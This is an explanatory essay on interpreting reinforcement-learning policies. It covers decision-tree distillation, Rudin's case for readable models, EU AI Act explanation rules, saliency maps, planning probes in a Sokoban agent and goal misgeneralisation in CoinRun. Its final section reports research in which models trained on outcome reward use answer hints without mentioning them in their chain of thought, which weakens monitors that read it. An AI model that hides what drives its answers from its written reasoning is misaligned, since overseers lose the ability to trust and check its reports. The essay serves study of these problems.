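An operator has to decide, often within minutes, whether to follow a recommendation or override it. To do this, the operator needs to know the reasons for that recommendation and what information the policy ignores. If the pre-cooling controller has no information about room bookings, an operator who expects 300 guests should buy more cooling than it recommends. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) gives an example from American courts. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether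 someone will be arrested after release, doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for the seriousness themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this.

A person affected by a decision needs to know the reasons for it in enough detail to dispute them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance or housing without such reasons. An auditor needs to understand the whole policy, including what it would do in situations that haven't happened.

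The European Union's AI Act has provisions for all three. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee and override the system. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, people who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires a particular kind of model.

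An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed Articles 13 and 14. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU laws already regulate. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses.

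The amendment left Article 86 with the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But the article's practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The right covers only Annex III uses and, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, excludes safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply. A sepsis system sold as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date. The pre-cooling controller is probably not high-risk, since it only lowers a bill.

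### Forms that a readable policy can take

A decision tree runs one test on one variable at a time, such as whether the morning price is above 2, and each result leads to another test or to an action. A rule list is an ordered series of "if … then" rules, and the first rule that fits decides the action. A short program can also compare variables and do arithmetic. A formula calculates a score for each action, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action.

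Some teams train a readable policy directly, and others train a neural network and then copy it into a readable form. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that train a readable policy directly and about 35 that copy a network. About half of the copies are decision trees.

A formula can be short without being easy to understand. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. With x for the car's position and v for its velocity, the scores are:

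Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

Don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, pushing left scores highest when the car is already rolling left with v below about −0.009. Otherwise pushing right scores highest, except close to top speed. The policy therefore pushes the car roughly the way it is already moving, which is a sensible strategy, but readers have to do the algebra to see this in the formula. Longer formulas are harder to interpret. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fits a formula with eight weighted variables to a Ms. Pac-Man agent, and one of the weights is 0.0000129. Few people could use that formula to predict the agent's next move.

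Kohler and colleagues distinguish between following a single decision and reading the whole policy. They rewrote each policy as plain Python code without loops or hidden operations, then measured how long the code took to choose an action and its size in bytes. Trees chose actions faster than small neural networks, because each decision uses only one path through the tree. But a compact network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. An operator who needs to follow single decisions should therefore care more about time, and an auditor who needs to read the whole policy should care more about size. Both measures are substitutes for tests with people. The results agree with earlier user studies, but a company would learn more by testing its own operators.

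### Copying a neural network into a tree

Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning is difficult because replacing a single test can change the tree's behaviour abruptly, whereas a neural network can improve through many tiny changes to its weights. *SPOT* (2025) explains that trying every tree is also impractical, because the number of trees grows so quickly with depth. A full tree of depth d contains 2ᵈ − 1 tests. If there are 10 candidates for each test, there are 10⁷ possible arrangements of tests at depth 3 and 10³¹ at depth 5.

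Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid both problems with a method called VIPER, which uses a trained network as a teacher:

1. Train a neural policy, along with estimates of its Q-values.
2. Run the neural policy and record each state it visits and the action it chooses there.
3. Draw a training set from these examples, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly, and fit a decision tree to it.
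4. Run the tree, record the states it visits, and label each one with the action the neural policy would have chosen.
5. Add the new examples to the old ones and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that take it to states the network rarely visits. A tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of how to recover. Kohler and colleagues found that copying the network this way did worse than the repeated method on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

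The weight of a state in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

which is the difference in value between following the neural policy and taking the worst available action. In the pre-cooling example, with prices of 1 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon, the two choices are worth −12.5 and −30, so the weight is 17.5. With prices of 3 and 4 they are worth −37.5 and −40, so the weight is only 2.5. The first state therefore appears seven times as often in the training set, if the tree visited both equally often.

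Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an artificial problem. One candidate policy disagrees with the teacher at a single step and gets no reward, while another disagrees at almost every step but gets nearly the maximum. Counting disagreements would select the policy with no reward, but weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses would select the better one. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions) for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for the same procedure without the weights. Even VIPER's trees can be larger than necessary, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

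### Checking every case

Suppose a team trains a pre-cooling policy while the afternoon price is always 3, and then copies it into a tree with three rules:

1. In the afternoon, buy whatever cooling the store can't supply.
2. In the morning, if the price is 2 or less, buy 12.5 units.
3. In the morning, if the price is above 2, buy nothing.

With an afternoon price of 3, buying ahead saves money whenever the morning price is below 2.4. If prices are whole numbers, the tree makes no mistakes in training. An auditor can then check all 25 combinations of morning and afternoon prices from 1 to 5. Buying ahead costs 12.5 times the morning price, and waiting costs 10 times the afternoon price. The tree makes the more expensive choice in five cases:

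| Morning price | Afternoon price | Tree's choice | Tree's bill | Lowest bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Buy ahead | 12.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | Buy ahead | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | Buy ahead | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | Wait | 40 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 5 | Wait | 50 | 37.5 |

The auditor can repair the tree by replacing its morning test with the building's general rule, which is to buy ahead when the morning price is below 0.8 times the afternoon price. The repaired tree is correct at every price, listed or not, as long as the storage loss and cooling need stay the same.

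The repaired test compares two variables. An ordinary tree, which tests one variable at a time, would need six morning tests to get all 25 cases right, and 14 if prices went up to 10. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses trees with tests that combine variables, and reports that these trees matched neural policies and that people could explain and edit them.

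Listing every case is impossible when variables such as position and speed are continuous, but a solver can still check them all at once. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified version of Pong in which the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. They wrote the game's physics and a 31-node tree as a set of inequalities, then had the solver search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The tree had a perfect average score over 50 games, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network didn't fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault.

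Bastani and colleagues fixed it by adding a test at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After each repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

They had no model of the physics of the real Atari game, so they couldn't prove the same thing there. They could only measure how much the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. The measurement took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, an existing tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

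### What readability costs in performance

The scores that Bastani and colleagues report range from no loss at all to a small one.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Neural policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

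The half-cheetah tree scored only 4% less than the network, but it has almost 4,900 leaves, so nobody could read it all. The Pong tree has 385. If it were balanced, each decision would take about nine tests, so an operator could follow a single move without understanding the overall strategy. Accepting a slightly lower score allows a much smaller tree. In Pong, 127 nodes were enough to score 20. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) makes it easier to choose between size and score by removing branches step by step and measuring the reward after each cut.

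In a broader comparison in 2025, Kohler and colleagues copied existing neural policies into about 40,000 simpler ones: linear formulas, trees of up to 128 nodes, trees with combined tests, and very small neural networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on classic control tasks, but on average did worse on simulated robots and Atari games.

No form of policy was best on every task. A small neural network best balanced score and simplicity on Lunar Lander, a landing exercise, and a tree did so on Pong. Simplicity sometimes improved performance, and only fairly simple policies succeeded at Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that a simple form can help a policy cope with new situations, much as other limits on a model's complexity do.

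None of the copies could solve Seaquest, a submarine game in which 180 numbers describe each state, compared with 20 in Pong. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict how long a good policy would take to choose an action, the number of state variables was by far the most useful input. But the Seaquest result is only weak evidence that no readable policy exists for the game. The Atari experiments used a few hundred copies, and the largest trees were a sixth of the size of VIPER's perfect Pong tree. The usual tree-fitting program also chooses a tree's tests one at a time, so it can miss a better combination.

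### Where readable policies stop being readable

Rules about images are hard to understand because a single pixel means almost nothing. An image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, and a rule about the brightness of pixel 3,012 wouldn't help an operator. Both Bastani's and Kohler's groups therefore gave their Atari decision trees the positions of objects instead of images. In a real system, another program has to find those objects, and if that program is a neural network, people can read the tree's rules but can't read how the network finds the objects.

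A decision tree with many variables is hard to read even when each variable has a clear meaning. If the right action depends on every combination of ten on-off readings, the tree needs 1,024 leaves. A controller that reads five sensors every five minutes and uses the past day's readings has 1,440 inputs, and its tree might test a temperature from 47 readings ago. Some neural policies compress their history into unnamed internal numbers, and testing those numbers in a tree doesn't make them meaningful.

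The AI Clinician's policy was also hard to interpret. It was a table, but a clustering program had defined the states, so a doctor could look up the advice for state 412 without learning what kind of patient that state represented.

A rule can also make an action clear without explaining its purpose. "Buy 12.5 units when the morning price is 2 or less" leaves out the reason for the purchase, which is the saving in the afternoon. A reader can work out that reason when the day has two steps, but with 288 steps they would have to simulate the consequences. Even the simplified Pong tree, with only 16 endings, had a fault that appeared only when several moves combined.

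Reading a small policy can still reveal some wrong goals before anyone runs it. The store-filling policy, for example, would have no price test in its tree, so an auditor could see that it ignores prices. This would be harder to see in a network trained on the same days.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10%. The problem is worse for sequences of decisions. If errors are independent, an explanation that is right at 90% of steps is right throughout a 20-step run only 12% of the time. A VIPER tree avoids this problem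 if it replaces the network, but not if it only explains the network's decisions.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Using more factors also creates more chances for typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

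The program that produced the three rules minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. It found the best possible list in under a minute, which shows that a search for readable models doesn't have to rely on approximate methods. Rudin accepts that such searches are often hard and that readable models take more expert time. She also blames commercial incentives, since a company can't easily charge for a rule that fits on a card.

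Rudin proposes that companies shouldn't be allowed to deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer has to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that this would rule out nearly all opaque models for such decisions. This proof would usually be impossible for sequential decisions, because nobody can search all the possible decision trees. Rudin's weaker proposal, that companies report how well readable alternatives perform, is more practical.

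The usual reply is that some tasks have no readable policy of equal quality. The Seaquest and half-cheetah results support this, although they show only that particular methods failed to find one. They also come from a game and a simulated robot, where nobody needs an explanation to protect a person's rights. Rudin's evidence, however, comes mostly from single predictions, such as whether someone will be arrested, rather than from choosing a series of actions that change what happens next. Those predictions are based on tables of meaningful variables, and she limits her strongest claim to such data.

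Research on mazes is closer to reinforcement learning. Kohler and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin that a small decision tree with combined tests can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. They object that people can't necessarily understand a policy just because it is called a tree. The proof does show that a policy doesn't always need a large network to perform well in a sequential task, but decisions in a hospital are much more complex than those in a maze.

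A direct test would compare the best readable policy with the best neural one on a high-stakes sequential task such as sepsis treatment. Old records are poorly suited to this comparison because too few of them match what a new policy would do, so they can't reveal a small difference. A hospital would have little evidence that the neural policy's extra complexity saved lives, so it should prefer the readable one unless a trial showed a clear benefit. A company that can safely run many live trials can measure the difference and decide whether it justifies the extra complexity. Lyft could run such trials, but it preferred a simple weighted sum to a neural network.

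## Explaining a neural policy after training

A team that keeps a neural network can still use a separate method after training to try to explain the network's decisions. Such an explanation is called post hoc, and its fidelity is how closely it matches what the policy does and why. A convincing explanation can still have low fidelity, so it needs testing like any other claim about the policy.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

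When a program labels an X-ray, the reasons for the label lie in the image and in the labelled examples from training. A policy also responds to its current input, but training shaped that response according to what happened after it acted. For example, the pre-cooling controller's morning purchase makes sense only because of the afternoon's bill.

Operators and auditors also need different explanations. Saulières sorts the methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or the whole policy.

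### Methods that compare inputs with outputs

Suppose a network has learned that the advantage of buying electricity ahead over waiting is 10q − 12.5p, where p is the morning price and q is the afternoon price, which the electricity company announces in advance. When p = 1 and q = 3, the advantage is 17.5, so the controller buys ahead.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, usually as coloured patches over an image. Some methods calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the controller, the gradient is −12.5 for the morning price and +10 for the afternoon price, so the map marks both. Other methods blur a small region of an image or paint over an object, then measure how much the output changes. All these methods mark only parts of the current input, so the controller's map would omit the 10 units of cooling that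 the building needs, because that number is built into the network's weights.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the situation that would have changed the action. For example, the controller would have waited if the morning price had been above 2.4 or the afternoon price below 1.25. This is useful to someone who wants to dispute a decision. Saulières notes that such methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning. The changed situation has to be possible and meaningful, but with images, a program can often find a faint pattern of noise that changes the network's output and that no person would notice. Such a pattern doesn't help an operator understand the decision.

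Reward decomposition estimates a separate value for each part of the reward. Because the parts' returns add up to the total return, their values sum to the total value. Suppose the building's reward counts discomfort as well as electricity, both measured in money, and the electricity price is 3 all day.

| Action | Electricity | Discomfort | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 12.5 units in the morning | −37.5 | −1 | −38.5 |
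| Buy nothing in the morning | −30 | −12 | −42 |

The controller buys ahead even though this adds 7.5 to the electricity bill, because the predicted reduction in discomfort is larger, at 11. An operator who knows that the building will be empty that afternoon therefore has a good reason to override it, which a saliency map would not have revealed. But the method only works if the reward has meaningful parts. AlphaZero received a single number for a win, draw or loss, which cannot be split this way. The estimates for each part can also be as inaccurate as any other learned values. If a separate network chooses the actions, as in actor-critic methods, these estimates may not be the reason for its choice.

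A summary of critical moments can help an auditor understand the whole policy, since nobody can review every decision that a controller acting every five minutes makes in a year. One way to choose the moments is to pick the states where the best and worst actions differ most in value, as VIPER does when it weights its examples. The auditor can then watch what the policy does in those states. But these values are the agent's own estimates. If the agent wrongly estimates that a frozen pipe hardly matters, the summary will leave out the times the agent ignored one.

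### Testing saliency maps by altering the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents. In 11 of 90 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

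Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on agents trained to play Atari games. Most saliency methods change pixels directly, which can produce images the game would never show, and a network's reaction to such images may mean little. The researchers instead used versions of the games that let them change the state of play, so the game itself rendered the new image.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall and hit the top rows from above. A saliency map of one trained agent strongly marked the tunnel, but the marking depended heavily on where the tunnel was, which a general habit of aiming at tunnels would not explain. If the agent had that habit, the marking should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the marking instead grew weaker on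 one side of the screen and stronger on the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore it.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the agent's saliency map often marked the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died earlier, and some alterations reduced reward more than others. Yet the saliency of the score hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map had correctly suggested that the score mattered, which is useful to know because a display shouldn't affect how well anyone plays. But it didn't show how the agent used the score or which alterations would reduce reward most.

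The third claim was that the agent paid attention to nearby enemies, which seemed to people watching the game to be marked more strongly. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

These tests support the advice in the paper's title, which is to use saliency maps for exploring and look elsewhere for explanations. They covered only two games and one type of agent, so they don't prove that every map is misleading. If a map of the cooling controller highlights the outdoor temperature, an engineer can change only that input in a simulator and see whether the purchases change.

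### The plans inside a Sokoban agent

Other methods examine a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a human-understandable concept from a list of activations g. It calculates a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k and predicts the answer with the highest score. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

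*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied both steps to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

The agent was a three-layer network that ran three times before each move. Each layer held 32 activations for every square of the grid and carried them over from one move to the next. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of what happens after each move. Even so, earlier work had found that such agents solved more levels if they had to wait a few steps before moving. This looked like planning, but a collection of learned habits might have produced the same effect.

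Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent two concepts for every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers labelled the squares after the games were over. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

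Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a plan on its own. Similar probes trained on the agent's view of the board instead of its activations did far worse. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network's information about each square was mostly in that square's activations.

Across the whole board, the probes' predictions formed routes of arrows that usually linked each box to a target, though occasionally an arrow was missing. As the network ran, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some games, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one route then switched to another target. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a route mid-game, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent sometimes failed to use it.

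They also built levels in which a box stands at the entrance of a corridor, next to a target. Pushing this box straight onto the target blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve, because there is another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14. That fits a search that works backward from the end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

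### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To test whether these routes controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

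| Layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors worked much better than the untrained ones at every layer. The results for untrained vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a meaningless disturbance could sometimes also turn the agent away from the short route. The clearest evidence is therefore the box result in layer 3, where untrained vectors almost never worked. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success rates fell, especially for the agent's own path.

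Interventions could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent always failed unless it had time to wait. Adding a suitable direction vector let it solve some of these levels without waiting, as if it had already finished planning.

The test levels were simple, however, and each set of 200 came from only 25 designs that the researchers rotated and reflected. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a similar network, trying to change single moves in difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but changing the activations altered the agent's action as intended in only 49.3% of cases. For the agent's own direction, the probe scored 72.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, and the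 interventions worked in just 7.1% of cases. Accuracy alone would have greatly overstated the probes' fidelity.

Some of these failures were sensible. For example, the agent tended to resist a change that would have trapped a box against a wall. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if it could produce any of the other directions, the success rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

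*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, found a more direct way to read the plans, using the network's channels. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square, one per channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that recorded planned routes. In one, for instance, a high activation at a square meant that a box there would later move right. Directly changing the route channels redirected boxes in 86.3% of cases and the agent's own movement in 53.2%. According to the researchers, probes gave weaker results because a probe also gives weight to channels that vary with the plan but have no effect on it.

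Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41.3%. The route channels therefore hold most of the plan. The other 37 also contribute, but the researchers could not find a meaning for 21 of them.

Because the channels had clear meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could also interpret the weights that connect them. Some weights extend a route by one square in its own direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. To check this, the researchers removed the connections between two competing channels, and both routes stayed active. When they made the route-extending weights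 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

This helps with a disagreement about whether the agent really searches. Bush and colleagues thought it evaluated possible routes and improved them. The 2024 study found strong evidence of a plan but no evidence of a step that compares the values of several complete plans, and it reported low confidence that no such step existed. The mechanism found in 2025 lies between these descriptions. Fragments of routes grow, compete and disappear, but the network never scores complete plans side by side.

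Examining the network's internals also explains behaviour that looks like a fault. The agent sometimes walks in circles before it pushes anything. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent was apparently gaining time to compute. An engineer who saw only the circling might have trained it away and made the agent worse.

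### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An explanation with high fidelity can still be useless to the people who receive it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to measure whether people predict the agent's actions better, or make better decisions, after seeing it. The test should include cases in which the agent is wrong. If a controller is right on 90 days out of 100 and its explanations persuade operators to accept every recommendation, the operators will also be right on 90 days, the same as the controller acting alone.

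Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran a test of this kind with four of the world's best chess players. They aimed to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and then to teach them to the players. They represented each concept as a vector in the network's activations, as a probe does, but without starting from a list of human concepts. For each concept, a program searched for the simplest vector that met a set of mathematical conditions. Some conditions covered a sequence of positions, so that the vector could represent the idea behind a plan. The search used both AlphaZero's network and its look-ahead calculations, because both affect which move AlphaZero chooses.

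The researchers then kept only concepts that contained information missing from the network's activations on human games and that another program, which lacked them, could learn from examples. They turned these concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

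After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a network's internal concepts, but it comes from only four people, and the study compared their results with their own earlier ones. The grandmasters also received examples without a description of the concept. They relied on their own skill to see what the examples had in common, which a building operator or a junior doctor might not be able to do.

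Another advantage of chess, as Schut and colleagues point out, is that it is much easier to confirm that a move is good than to confirm a new idea in medicine. Doctors who learned from a flawed treatment policy would learn its flaws too, and might not discover them for years.

### Good behaviour in training can hide the wrong goal

The Sokoban agent's training reward favoured short routes by deducting 0.1 points for every step. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the route channels recorded this penalty. The agent usually chose the shorter route simply because a shorter route finishes growing sooner. The researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths. The agent's internal measure of a good route therefore differed from its training reward, although the difference did little harm.

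*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a more serious difference in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent reached it reliably, even though the obstacles varied from level to level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

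The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for reaching the coin, but running to the right earned it just as many points in training. This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the controller that fills its store regardless of the price.

Success rates in the new levels can also overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal, because an agent that simply moves right will often run into the coin. According to *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent trained with the coin on the right collected it in 59.13% of levels, while a program that picked at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's ability to avoid dying could easily explain the small difference.

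Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher near the end of the level. A saliency map of the critic marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Someone who saw the coin marked on that map might have concluded that the agent valued it, and only comparing the estimates with and without the coin showed otherwise.

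They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, and the policy had learned to move right, while the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. In an actor-critic system, any explanation that relies on value estimates, including reward decomposition and summaries of critical moments, may therefore describe a goal that the policy doesn't pursue.

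Sometimes even a person could not tell from the training data which goal was intended. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which did not establish whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When they then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Other tasks need more variety, so a team can't assume that a few unusual examples will be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained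 an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on location until they let the cheese appear in quite a large area around the corner.

### What it would take for larger policies

All of these experiments used games, and the most complete explanation is of a small network. The version of the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, while a language model with 8 billion has about 6,000 times as many. The Sokoban network was also easier to study because it keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan about that square. They could also guess the relevant concepts from the rules, which helped because a probe can only find a concept that somebody thought of testing. A controller that reads hundreds of sensors, or a model that writes text, has neither advantage.

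If people have to inspect every channel, the effort grows quickly with the size of the network. At 10 minutes per channel, a researcher would need two working days for the 96 channels of the Sokoban network, but more than eight years for 100,000 channels. Automatic labelling helps, and Taufeeque and colleagues used a simple version of it to confirm their findings in four more networks trained from different random starts. Such automation matters to anyone who retrains a policy regularly, because every new version may need a new explanation.

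Researchers have traced some mechanisms in commercial language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque and colleagues note that each of these explanations applies to a single prompt, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. An explanation of one answer can help investigate an incident, but an auditor can't use it to predict what the model will do next. Language models also write out reasoning that people can read, but that text must be tested separately to see whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

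Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. For a team with a policy to approve now, testing it in a changed situation takes less work than reverse-engineering the network. Moving the coin immediately revealed the agent's wrong goal and required no knowledge of its weights. The Langosco group knew to move the coin because it had placed every coin itself. A company that trains on years of building records may not know which conditions always occurred together, so it should first search the records for such coincidences, then separate them one at a time in a simulator.

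## Judging language agents by their written reasoning

Language models seem easier to explain than the Sokoban agent because they write a chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer or action. Investigators don't need a probe to find a plan written in this text. They can read the text after an incident, and a second language model, called a monitor, can read it during a run and raise an alarm.

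The text is still an output of the policy, and a model can write a convincing account of a decision it reached in another way. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### What the reward leaves out

Training on tasks with checkable answers usually rewards only the result, so it reinforces the written reasoning in a successful attempt whether or not that reasoning describes how the agent reached its answer.

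Rewarding only correct answers can make a model more likely to leave things out of its written reasoning. Suppose a question contains a hint that gives away the answer. At first, the model ignores the hint and fails in 40% of attempts, uses the hint and mentions it in 12%, and uses it without mentioning it in 48%. Both kinds of success earn a reward of 1 and failures earn 0, so the average reward is 0.6. If the policy has one parameter for each kind of attempt, the average policy-gradient update to a parameter is proportional to how common that kind is, multiplied by its reward minus the average. That gives 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.048 for successes that mention the hint and 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 for those that don't. With a learning rate of 1, a single update raises the ratio of unmentioned to mentioned use from 4 to about 4.6.

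*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar result with a real model. The model was trained on arithmetic questions with hints. 75% of the hints were correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them. Changing the updates so that the answer depended more on the written steps made the hints' influence more visible, and one version also made the model less likely to follow wrong hints.

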